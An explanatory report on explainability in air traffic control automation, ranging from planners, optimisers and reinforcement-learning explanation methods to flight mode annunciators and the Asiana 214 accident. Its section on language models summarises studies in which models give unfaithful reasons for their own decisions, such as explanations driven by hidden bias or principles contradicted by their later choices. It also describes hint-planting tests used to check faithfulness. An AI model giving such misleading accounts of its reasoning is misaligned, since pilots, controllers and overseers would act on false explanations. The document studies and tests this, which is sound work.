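A planner tries out sequences of actions before committing to one. Kent and colleagues built a planner called Agent Mallard as part of Project Bluebird, the British research programme that also produced Hawk. They designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes with parallel lanes on either side, so it mostly chooses between lanes, levels and speeds.

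Every few seconds, Mallard takes in the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes. It gives each one its most efficient plan, as if no other traffic existed, and simulates up to an hour ahead with variations in wind and pilot response. When two aircraft come too close in the simulation, the search for a solution leaves a decision record with four parts:

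- **The conflict.** This identifies the two aircraft and when they will be too close.
- **Its class.** Mallard sorts conflicts by four vertical patterns, three relative headings and three relative speeds, which makes 36 combinations. "Parallel, level, aircraft 1 faster" is a catch-up.
- **The chosen strategy.** Each class has a list of manoeuvres that experts have ranked. For a head-on pair at the same level, the list begins with moving both aircraft sideways into other lanes. Sending one aircraft down and sending one up come later.
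- **The changed plan.** Mallard traces the conflict back to the planned action that caused it and replaces only that part. Each new action has a condition that starts it and another that ends it.

Mallard then simulates the whole sector again. If the change has caused another conflict, it tries to solve that too, up to a depth of three changes. If that fails, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy on the list.

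The record for a hypothetical head-on pair could produce this message: "A and B head-on at FL330 in 13 minutes. Both take left lane, rejoin after passing." A controller can check that this keeps the aircraft apart. The lanes lie 3.5 nautical miles either side of the route's centreline, so two aircraft flying in opposite directions end up 7 miles apart if both move left. Under the navigation standard, each stays within a mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them.

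The explanation is almost guaranteed to be faithful, since Mallard used these same entries to make the decision. Questions that go beyond the record are harder to answer. If a controller asks why B didn't climb, "a climb was unsafe" would be a plausible answer but possibly a false one, because Mallard may never have tested a climb. It accepts the first complete safe plan it finds, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that a lower-ranked strategy might give a slightly shorter path. The record also omits why the experts ranked lane changes above climbs.

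Another difficulty is that Mallard looks for conflicts that would happen only if radio contact failed and the aircraft kept following their last clearances for 15 minutes. The controller may see nothing wrong on the screen, so unless the message includes "if radio fails", the controller could reasonably conclude that Mallard has made a mistake.

Kent and colleagues would keep the whole record for training, testing and reviews, where an instructor could replay each decision. They think showing it to controllers during routine work would be an unnecessary mental burden. The everyday display would show planned tracks, the points where clearances fall due, clearances ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Controllers could ask for the rest. This seems sensible because the conflict alert includes the trigger, which controllers can check most easily, and omits the class and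 the ranking. However, they have built only prototypes of the two displays and have not yet tested their effectiveness with controllers.

### Optimisers

An optimiser scores every possible plan, for example on delay and extra distance, and looks for the one with the lowest score. Falcon, the agent that the controllers watched alongside Hawk, starts with the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector. It finds the aircraft that get in the way, then the aircraft that get in their way, and optimises the plans of the whole group together.

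This makes the reason harder to state. A might turn to make room for C, which is moving to avoid B, and looking at A and B alone would not reveal the connection. The controllers liked seeing complete plans, but one called Falcon's display "a lot to interpret". Kent and colleagues add that optimised routes can meet every mathematical constraint and still look erratic to controllers, who prefer tidy headings and standard flows. That preference is difficult to express as a quantity to minimise.

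The system can explain a plan by forcing the optimiser to use the option that the controller expected, solving the problem again and reporting the difference, such as "leaving A on course delays B by four minutes". This is better than "this plan had the lowest total cost", which is faithful but which nobody can check on a radar screen. Solving the problem again requires a fast algorithm. The one in *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) found a path in 3.69 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, which is quick enough to test a controller's alternatives during the conversation. It treats aircraft already in the sector as moving obstacles and routes each new arrival around them, so any detour to avoid traffic can be traced to particular aircraft. However, giving priority to whoever arrived first may make traffic less efficient overall. Zou and colleagues designed the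 method to be interpretable but did not test that with controllers.

### Showing the constraints instead

Another approach is to show the controller which actions are possible without giving the algorithm's reasons. The solution-space diagram does this for headings and speeds. Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 450 knots and aircraft B is 40 nautical miles ahead at the same level, flying south at 450 knots.

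1. Draw a plot where each point is a possible velocity for A. The direction from the centre is the heading and the distance from the centre is the speed. Circles mark A's minimum and maximum speeds, so its options lie in the ring between them.
2. On a map, draw a circle of 5 nautical miles around B, then draw the two lines from A that just touch it. Each makes an angle of arcsin(5/40), or about 7.2 degrees, with the line from A to B. If A's motion *relative to B* points between these two lines, A will enter the circle.
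3. Relative motion is A's velocity minus B's. To make the cone apply to A's own velocity, copy it onto the plot with its tip at B's velocity.
4. Colour the part of the ring inside the cone red. Repeat this for the other aircraft nearby.
5. Mark A's present velocity. If it lies in the red, A is heading for a loss of separation, and any point in the clear part of the ring avoids it.

When A and B fly at the same speed, turning A by some angle turns its relative motion by half that angle. A must therefore turn by more than 14.4 degrees, so 15 degrees is enough. If the controller waits until B is 20 miles away, the cone is twice as wide and A has to turn 29 degrees. Changing speed alone doesn't help, because every speed straight ahead is red. The controller can see both facts on the diagram without calculating anything, though the diagram assumes that B holds its course and that A turns instantly.

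*Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) uses the size of the remaining space to measure how difficult a conflict is to solve. According to Zou and colleagues, the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-level traffic over part of north-west Europe, introduced a conflict-resolution display based on this idea into daily operations in 2024. They also describe the related travel space representation, which marks on the map where a controller could safely place a single turning point.

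These displays let a controller check a proposed turn whatever algorithm produced it. They don't explain why the automation turned aircraft A right by 20 degrees when a 15-degree left turn was also free of conflicts. In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, Berning (2021) calls this missing explanation *agent transparency*, as opposed to *domain transparency*, which covers the physical limits of the problem.

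Berning's planner divides the sector into a grid and works forwards from the aircraft to find cells it can reach. It then works backwards from the exit to find complete routes, and picks either the shortest or the one with the most separation. It only checks certain positions at certain times, so the display can show a clear gap that the planner never checked. Berning added the planner's steps to the travel space display and tested it on ten people. As the display showed more of the steps, they understood the planner better and also felt that they understood it better. But they were studying static traffic pictures, and a controller with moving traffic would have less time to look.

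### Learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. The trained network is called a *policy*, and it takes the current situation as input and outputs an action. Nobody writes the policy's rules, so there are no rules to log. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a Bluebird agent in an imagined future trial, describes a policy network with about 8,300 adjustable numbers. That is tiny by modern standards, but a controller would still learn nothing by reading them.

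Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, tried to recover reasons from a simple policy. It steers one aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it can turn the aircraft left or right by 5 degrees or keep it straight. The network receives the aircraft's position, heading and distance to the target, along with the centre of the no-fly zone, and estimates the future reward for each action. The program takes the action with the highest estimate.

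The explanation is a *saliency map*, here a bar chart showing how much the highest estimate would change if each input changed slightly. On a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were tallest while the aircraft was skirting it, and the bar for distance to the target was tallest near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's choices depend mainly on safety at first and on reaching the target later.

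The chart supports a weaker conclusion than that, because an input can raise the estimates for all three actions equally, which makes its bar tall without affecting the choice between them. To explain a left turn, the chart would need to show what changes the difference between the estimate for turning left and those for the alternatives. The no-fly zone also stays in the same place throughout the experiment as described, so training gave the network no examples of what should happen when the zone moves. The network's sensitivity to those coordinates may therefore mean very little. No controllers took part, and even a perfect chart would not show them which way to expect the next turn or when the aircraft would return to its route.

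Reward decomposition comes closer to a controller's language. Engineers train the network to estimate each part of the reward separately, so that they can compare two actions part by part. In this invented example, higher totals are better:

| Action | Separation | Staying on route | Few commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | −1 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Hold heading | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

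The policy turns left to maintain separation, even though this adds a detour and an extra command. This explanation gives the purpose and the trade-off but doesn't identify the other aircraft involved. The Bluebird case study describes the method as most useful to developers who want to know a policy's overall priorities, because the agent maximises reward far into the future. Zou and colleagues cite work by Herman that used the method to explain individual manoeuvres.

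### Shapley values

Shapley values divide an output among the inputs that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share the winnings of a group among its members. To apply them to a policy, engineers add the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average the results over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the share is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

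Here S is a set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. The sum runs over every such set.

Suppose a policy slows an aircraft by 20 knots when it is light and flying through turbulence, because gusts jolt a light aircraft harder. The policy would slow the aircraft by 12 knots for turbulence alone and by 4 knots for low weight alone.

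| Order of adding the inputs | Turbulence contributes | Low weight contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence, then low weight | 12 | 8 |
| Low weight, then turbulence | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 14 | 6 |

The shares are 14 and 6 knots, which add up to 20. An engineer could use such shares from thousands of flights to check whether the policy relies too much on weight.

"Turbulence 14, weight 6" is of little use to a pilot, because the aircraft will regain 16 knots when the turbulence ends, not the 14 a pilot would expect. Low weight alone accounts for only 4 of the 20 knots lost. The two inputs together produce 4 knots more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation splits this extra amount equally between them. The shares also depend on what value stands in for an "absent" input, so an engineer who replaces the actual weight with a typical one will get different numbers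 from one who uses the maximum.

The shares also lack a trigger level, a purpose, an end condition and an action for the listener. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample. Inputs also tend to change together, as altitude and fuel weight do on a long flight, and treating them separately can create situations that never occur. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers Causal SHAP, a variant that accounts for these dependencies. It also reports two studies in which a simpler substitute model produced explanations faster than a standard Shapley method.

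### Contrastive answers

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *instead of something else*. Berning takes this idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who drew on social science research. Berning describes two kinds of answer: a counterfactual answer, which gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result, and a "why-not" answer, which explains why the alternative the user had in mind didn't happen.

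For the slowdown, a contrastive answer would be "with light turbulence I would have kept the speed". To find it, engineers hold the other inputs fixed, lower the turbulence one step at a time and rerun the policy until its output changes. The answer uses the pilots' scale for turbulence, so they can compare it with what they feel. It also suggests when the speed will increase again.

In the toy case the answer isn't quite true, because low weight alone still reduces the speed by 4 knots. A designer could include that number in the answer or decide that 4 knots doesn't count as a change. The second option is reasonable here, since 4 knots is well below ICAO's 10-knot reporting threshold.

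The designer also has to choose which input to vary. "A heavier aircraft would have slowed less" may be equally correct, but the crew can't add weight in flight. For controllers, the distance to the other aircraft is a better choice. In the Bluebird case study's example, the agent would not have turned A if B had been 5 nautical miles further away. A controller who thinks B is already far enough away then knows what to object to. The answer has to describe a situation within the range the policy was trained on, because the policy's output may be arbitrary outside it.

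### Testing whether a reason is faithful

If turbulence caused the slowdown, replaying the same moment without turbulence should leave the speed at Mach 0.80. Engineers can run this test in a simulator for any system, including one they can't see inside.

One replay may not be enough. Suppose there is also slower traffic ahead, and three different systems all give the message "Turbulence: slowing to Mach 0.76". The table shows the speed each would choose:

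| Conditions in the replay | Turbulence was the cause | Traffic was the cause | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence and traffic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Traffic only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Turbulence only | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Removing the turbulence exposes the system that was really slowing for traffic, because its speed stays at 0.76. But the system in the last column, whose stated reason was true but incomplete, also stays at 0.76. Only the further replays distinguish the two systems. The crew would want to know about the traffic in both cases, because smooth air alone won't bring the speed back.

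The test also needs a control, as Rastogi (2026) found in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Six small language models chose among candidates, such as films, from short profiles, and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. With four options, three of the models changed their choice more often when given the missing fact than when given the irrelevant sentence. The difference was not clear for the other three models, or for the first three when they had six options.

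The most robust result was that the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile criticised in the model's output than in one not mentioned there. Some choices therefore changed simply because the text had changed. In the turbulence test, engineers should also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a distant aircraft's call sign, and check that the speed stays the same.

Sometimes a replay is unnecessary because the input data already contradict the stated reason. In about 32% of the specific rejections that Rastogi examined, the fact cited as missing was in the profile. The equivalent in air traffic control would be rejecting a descent on the grounds that the lower level is occupied when the input data show it is empty.

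Language models can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run therefore can't show whether an explanation is faithful. An engineer would have to run each version many times and compare how often the action changes.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can turn almost any description of a situation into fluent prose. When engineers ask a model to explain a decision it made itself, the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the decision.

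There is evidence that language models can sound like air traffic controllers more easily than they can make correct decisions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in realistic exchanges. The best setup scored 0.31 out of 1 for overlap with a human controller's wording. Giving the models a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the human, but their scores from automated judges did not improve. The paper recommends keeping current models out of the control loop but letting them draft routine transmissions.

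Research on stated reasons comes mostly from outside aviation, and its results are mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. Even with ordinary questions, models sometimes took illogical shortcuts or justified answers that came from an unstated bias. Models trained to reason at length did better but still had these faults.

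Researchers commonly test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checking whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes more direct tests, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. The results depend on the model and the task, so a good result on exam questions does not guarantee a good result on a descent clearance.

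Contrastive answers from language models can be uninformative or wrong. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when models described a change that would reverse their decision, the change tended to be so large that it was bound to work. Their attempts at the smallest change often failed to reverse the decision. The answer "In perfectly smooth air I would have kept the speed" is safe but useless. "In slightly weaker turbulence I would have kept the speed" would be more useful if it were true.

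In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model edited a text to change its own verdict, then judged the edited version. For each doubling of model size, the verdict changed about 12 percentage points more often. When the researchers told a model to identify its key reasons before editing, the edits matched human reasons better but changed the verdict less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, which would make them worse for a pilot.

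The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including several from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered questions about medical records, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the answers to 7,000 slightly altered questions, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

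gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. Explanations from the model that made the decision also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own decisions contain some information about how it decides.

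But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma, a vehicle could either continue and kill four men or swerve into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation gave a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A pilot who relied on a stated principle like that would expect the wrong manoeuvre.

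Newer models may do better, but they would need testing on aviation decisions. The test would also need to check whether the explanation gives the actual reason for the decision. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a method that gives the model its own explanation as evidence, edits the explanation and checks whether the answer changes to match. Passing this test shows that the answer depends on the explanation once the model has read it, but an invented explanation could also pass.

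### Free text or templates

The alternative to free text is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps that the software fills from the planner's state. For the slowdown, the template might be "[Trigger]: slowing to Mach [target] until [end condition]."

Suppose the planner has slowed the aircraft to keep its distance from aircraft C, and there is also moderate turbulence. A language model that receives the flight data and the new speed might write "Slowing to Mach 0.76 for moderate turbulence". The reason is wrong, but a program that checks the message against the data would find no error, because the speed is correct and the turbulence is real. The template uses the trigger that the planner stored and produces "Spacing: slowing to Mach 0.76 until C is 10 miles ahead". Only this message gives the crew the condition for speeding up again.

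Templates can also be unfaithful. If the planner calculates several speed limits and uses the lowest, it has to store which one was lowest so that the template can report it. A careless designer might instead fill the trigger gap with "turbulence" whenever the turbulence sensor is active, and the template would then give the same false reason as the language model. Engineers should therefore run the replay test on templates as well, although once they correct a fault in a template, they can expect it to stay corrected.

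The main weakness of templates is that someone has to write them in advance, so they suit routine speed changes and two-aircraft conflicts but can't cover every question a controller might ask. A language model is more useful here if it interprets the question and the planner supplies the answer. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes earlier systems built on a similar principle, where controllers state their preferences in ordinary language and the model can only filter or rank solutions from a conventional solver. It also lists recurring problems with language models in air traffic control, including invented facts, sensitivity to prompt wording and slow responses.

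With this arrangement, a controller could ask "Why not take B up?" The language model would turn the question into a request to test B climbing to flight level 340, the planner would simulate the climb, and a template would report "B to FL340: conflict with D in 6 minutes". If the model selected A by mistake, the controller would see A's call sign in the answer.

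## How automation announces what it is doing and what it will do next

Automation can use a fixed sentence template to give a crew the true reason for a speed change, but few airliners have anywhere to display the sentence. Pilots follow what the autopilot and autothrottle are doing mostly by reading a few abbreviations on a screen. Controllers see even less of what an aircraft's automation is about to do, although data links and synthetic voices are starting to change that.

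### The flight mode annunciator

The abbreviations appear on the flight mode annunciator, usually a strip across the top of the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that shows speed, height and attitude. According to the reference article *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, the strip shows which modes are active and which are armed. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over when some condition is met. Displaying an armed mode therefore gives pilots a conditional plan, as Pritchett's sentence about turbulence does.

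The layout varies between aircraft. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) describes a five-column layout that shows thrust, vertical modes, lateral modes, the instrument approach, and whether the autopilot, flight director and autothrust are engaged. The flight director draws bars on the display to show a pilot how to steer by hand.

Modes often change when nobody has pressed a button. On a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in July 2013, the crew armed the mode that follows the localizer, a radio beam marking the runway's centreline. The aircraft held its heading for another 41 seconds, then switched to localizer mode when it reached the beam. The pilot monitoring called out the change 13 seconds later. Changing one mode can also change another. When a 777 pilot changes how the autopilot controls height, for example, the autothrottle often changes mode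 too.

Airlines train pilots to check the strip after every selection, which catches a wrong button press. This training helps less with a later change, because the pilot has done nothing at that moment to prompt a check.

### How often pilots lose track

Pilots and researchers call it an *automation surprise* when the automation works as designed but does something the pilot did not expect. In 1989 the researcher Earl Wiener surveyed almost 300 Boeing 757 pilots. About 55% agreed that the plane's automation still did things that surprised them, and about 30% that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

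In the NASA report *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Feary, McCrobie and colleagues add that Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University found higher figures in 1992, with 67% of pilots agreeing with the first statement and 40% with the second. Feary and colleagues say the aircraft was the Airbus A320. That may be a mistake, because the survey paper *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* describes previous studies as limited to an earlier generation of computerised cockpits.

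Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined pilots' operational experiences with an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of the flight management system. In this line of research, *mode awareness* means knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. A later full-mission simulation study found that mode errors and surprises still occurred on the more advanced A320. The study treats poor mode awareness as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, which is close to Norman's complaint about the silent autopilot.

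One harmless surprise in a career would be enough for a pilot to agree that the automation can be surprising. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, measured what pilots did. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches by commanding a flight path angle. During one approach, an experimenter secretly engaged the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended steeply below the intended path. Ten of the twelve pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had strayed significantly from the path.

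Real incidents have a wider mix of causes. Feary and colleagues summarise a study of 184 automation surprises that pilots reported to a confidential US safety system between 1990 and 1994. Crews failed to detect or anticipate a mode change in 20% of them and made mistakes entering data in 46%, with some reports falling into several categories. A better mode label may not expose a data-entry mistake, because the aircraft may be in the right mode but flying to the wrong target.

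### Two descents with the same label

Pilots may also look at the annunciator and learn little from it. In a survey of FedEx crews who flew the MD-11, a three-engined airliner, 59% of the 203 respondents said they always or usually used the annunciator to see what the vertical guidance was doing, while 98% said the same of the speed scale beside it. Feary and colleagues, who ran the survey, thought the problem was partly what the labels described.

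The MD-11's annunciator named the controls. "PITCH" in the speed window meant that the aircraft was holding its speed by raising or lowering the nose, and "IDLE" in the altitude window meant that the engines were at idle. The same pair of words appeared in more than three different situations, including these two:

- Air traffic control has kept the aircraft high, beyond the point where it should have started down. The automation descends fast, at about 10 knots below the speed limit, to get back to its ideal path as soon as possible.
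- The flight management system has calculated a path that is too steep at the start. The automation holds a lower speed and waits, because the path becomes shallower further down and will meet the aircraft.

In one example, the strip read "355 PITCH" and "IDLE 14000" in the first case, and "340 PITCH" and "IDLE 14000" in the second. Only the target speed differed. A pilot in the first case needs to know that the aircraft is late and may miss an altitude restriction ahead, but can't tell this from those words.

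A pilot could in theory work out the situation from the other displays. But the MD-11's software used 289 rules to choose its modes and targets, and pilots received little or no training in how that part of the system behaved.

### Asiana 214

The 777 that captured the San Francisco localizer was Asiana Airlines flight 214. A few minutes later it struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. A trainee captain was flying, an instructor was monitoring him, and a first officer was watching from a third seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes how they lost automatic speed control without noticing.

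The aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot flying had set 3,000 feet on the autopilot panel, the altitude the crew would climb to if they abandoned the landing. At about 1,550 feet he selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But this mode takes the aircraft to the set altitude, so the automation began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On a 777 in that mode, overriding the levers by hand puts the autothrottle into HOLD, in which it doesn't move the levers or control speed.

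The long extracts from the report that Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces make it possible to match the labels with what was controlling the speed:

| Time | Autothrottle label | Vertical mode label | What controlled speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:21:49 | HOLD | FLCH SPD | Autopilot, by raising and lowering the nose |
| 11:23:57 | SPD | V/S | Autothrottle |
| 11:26:26 | THR | FLCH SPD | Autopilot, by raising the nose |
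| 11:26:33 | HOLD | FLCH SPD | The pilot flying |

The first and last rows have the same two labels, HOLD and FLCH SPD. Five minutes before the accident sequence began, these labels were harmless because the autopilot was engaged and controlling speed. When they returned, the autopilot was off and only the pilot was controlling speed, although the display still showed the letters "SPD". To spot the danger, he had to consider the state of the autopilot as well as the two labels.

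When HOLD replaced THR, a green box appeared around the new label for 10 seconds. During that time the instructor said "speed", and the pilot flying gave the target as 137 knots, set it, and then asked for the flight director to be switched off. The instructor, the pilot flying and the observer all failed to notice the new mode.

Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the accident, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have engaged and held the approach speed. The 777 has an automatic "wake-up" for low speed, which at that flap setting works at 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots in this case. The aircraft had fallen below that speed 19 seconds before impact, but the wake-up does not work in HOLD mode.

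Seeing the label would probably not have been enough. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle resumed speed control whenever a pilot let go of the levers, so he could have read HOLD and still expected it to add power. Other Asiana instructors were also confused. When investigators described a similar sequence to them, one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in speed mode, and another did not know what it would do. A simulator instructor who had trained the airline's 777 crews since 2006 did not learn until 2012 that HOLD removed low-speed protection.

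A message such as "Thrust is manual, speed not controlled" would have addressed both problems, because pilots can understand it without knowing the autothrottle's logic. The crew would still have had to notice it, and they also missed the low airspeed, which was below target for 28 seconds before anyone moved the levers. The weather was clear, and lights beside the runway showed that they were too low. The board attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A plain message would mainly have reduced the effect of expectancy, by contradicting the belief that something else was controlling the speed.

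The board's probable cause was four failures by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed inadequately and started the go-around too late. The board did not find that the automation had failed, and Cox writes that the automation worked exactly as designed. But the board's first contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were the pilot's poor training in visual approaches, the instructor's poor supervision, fatigue, and the crew's non-standard communication about those systems. For instance, the pilot flying did not announce flight level change when he selected it, so the instructor missed a chance to object.

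Neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors mention the annunciator. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, thinks investigators too readily point out that a mode was "clearly" displayed. In his view, HOLD was tucked away at the top of a crowded screen. He also thinks the pilot missed a better cue. The 777's autothrottle moves the thrust levers, so a pilot with a hand on them would have felt that they were at idle, without having to interpret a label.

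A missed chance to restore speed control was even less visible. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment with the autopilot disconnected, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots. The crew recalled switching both off and then turning the instructor's back on, but the recorder showed that the instructor's had stayed on throughout. The board's presentation *Operational Factors* notes that Boeing's manuals did not mention this use of the switches, so a crew that switched both off out of habit could have regained speed control without ever knowing they had lost it.

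### A panel that named the manoeuvre

Feary and colleagues had tried replacing control labels with descriptions of behaviour 15 years earlier, in a display they called the Guidance-Flight Mode Annunciator. It gave one name for the whole manoeuvre, such as "CLIMB", "CRUISE", "EARLY DESCENT" or "LATE DESCENT", where the MD-11's strip showed "PITCH" and "IDLE". The two descents that had looked alike became "355, LATE DESCENT 14000" and "340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000".

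The announcement "Late descent" also gives part of the reason. From it, the pilot learns that the aircraft is above its path because it started down late, which explains the high speed and means it may miss a restriction. To understand "Descent overspeed", a pilot must already know that it means the calculated path was too steep, and might otherwise mistake it for a warning.

Feary and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator with 27 MD-11 pilots, 25 from FedEx and two from Swissair, assigned at random to three groups. The first group flew with the ordinary strip and had no extra training. The second also flew with the ordinary strip, but took a lesson of about two hours on vertical guidance on a laptop the night before. The third took the same lesson, with pictures of the new strip, and then flew with the new strip.

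Each pilot flew from Portland to Seattle and kept the automation in its fully automatic vertical mode for as long as possible. The experimenter stopped the simulator at eight points and asked what the aircraft was doing and what it would do after the next change. Pilots also had to set up the next annunciator display on a kind of slide rule, by moving strips of words and numbers behind windows. These are the shares of correct answers:

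| Task | Old strip | Old strip and training | New strip and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the next display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current behaviour and targets | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Current behaviour only | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| Next behaviour and targets | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Next altitude target only | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The group with the new strip did significantly better than the untrained group on the overall scores. Training alone did not produce a significant gain. Feary and colleagues write that it raised the average on every measure, but on the overall score for the next situation, the trained pilots scored two points lower than the untrained ones. With so few pilots per group, gains or losses of that size mean little.

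The effect of the strip alone is harder to establish, because nobody used it without the training. Pilots who had both did clearly better than those who had only the training on just one task, the slide-rule task. That task was easier for the strip's users because they had to choose one name for the manoeuvre, while the other groups had to choose two modes. The answer sheets also used the same names as the new strip, so its users could copy a term that the others had to work out. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

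The pilots who used the new strip had less experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours compared with 1,022 for the training group and 1,672 for the untrained group. One would expect less experienced pilots to know the system less well, so this difference probably did not favour the new strip.

The experiment differed from the Asiana crew's situation in two ways. The simulator stopped before each set of questions, with the display in full view, so the experiment tested whether pilots could interpret a label but not whether they would notice it during a busy approach. The experiment also kept pilots in full automation as far as possible, whereas the pilot of Flight 214 was flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the autothrottle nominally on. Feary and colleagues thought pilots had more trouble with such mixed arrangements and wanted to extend the strip to cover them.

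Pilots in the new-strip group overwhelmingly liked it, but several were uneasy that the speed window no longer showed "PITCH" and "THRUST", which had told them how the aircraft was controlling its speed. Feary and colleagues had treated the words as redundant and suggested that a later version could restore them. Restoring them seems wise after Asiana 214, because "DESCENT" alone would not have shown that no automation was controlling the speed. Pilots need the name of the manoeuvre to predict what comes next, and they also need to know which parts of it the automation has left to them.

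### What an aircraft transmits to the ground

Controllers have traditionally used radar to see what an aircraft is doing and relied on the pilot's radio calls to learn what it will do next. Aircraft can now send some of the settings that feed the cockpit displays directly to the controller's screen.

The simplest announcement of what an aircraft will do next is its selected altitude, the level the crew has set on the autopilot panel. An aircraft with an enhanced Mode S transponder, the device that answers radar interrogations, can transmit it along with its heading and speed. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb to flight level 240, but the pilot mishears and sets 340. If the aircraft is passing flight level 200 at 2,000 feet per minute, the controller has two minutes to see "340" beside its call sign and correct the mistake. Radar height alone would show the error only after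 the aircraft had climbed through its cleared level.

The selected altitude is an imperfect guide to what the crew intends, and it doesn't explain why. An aircraft may level off earlier because its flight management system contains a restriction, and a pilot flying by hand can ignore the setting. On final approach, crews routinely select the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Flight 214 was descending through 1,550 feet to land with 3,000 feet selected. The autopilot tried to climb, and a controller who took the setting literally would have expected the aircraft to do so.

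ADS-C (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Contract) provides much more of the plan. A ground system sets up a "contract" with the aircraft's equipment that specifies what to report and when, such as at fixed intervals or after a particular change. One report, the Extended Projected Profile, contains the flight management system's predicted route, with the height, speed and time at up to 128 points. It can include the point where the aircraft will start its descent, which a controller would otherwise have to estimate or ask about.

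This comes close to transmitting a strategy, and it also conveys a few of the reasons behind it. If the profile shows the aircraft levelling off at a waypoint where it also lists an altitude restriction, the controller can see why. Most changes appear without a reason. If the crew of the airliner in turbulence enters Mach 0.76 into the flight management system, the predicted time at a point 400 nautical miles ahead becomes nearly three minutes later. The controller can see the delay but not whether it comes from turbulence, fuel saving or a technical fault.

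The profile also leaves out plans that exist only in the crew's heads or in another part of the automation. If the crew plans to slow down in turbulence, the profile does not show this until someone enters the new speed. Once a controller has turned the aircraft off its route, the profile may describe a path the aircraft is no longer following. A report can therefore include whether the aircraft is flying its planned route and vertical path or something the crew has selected.

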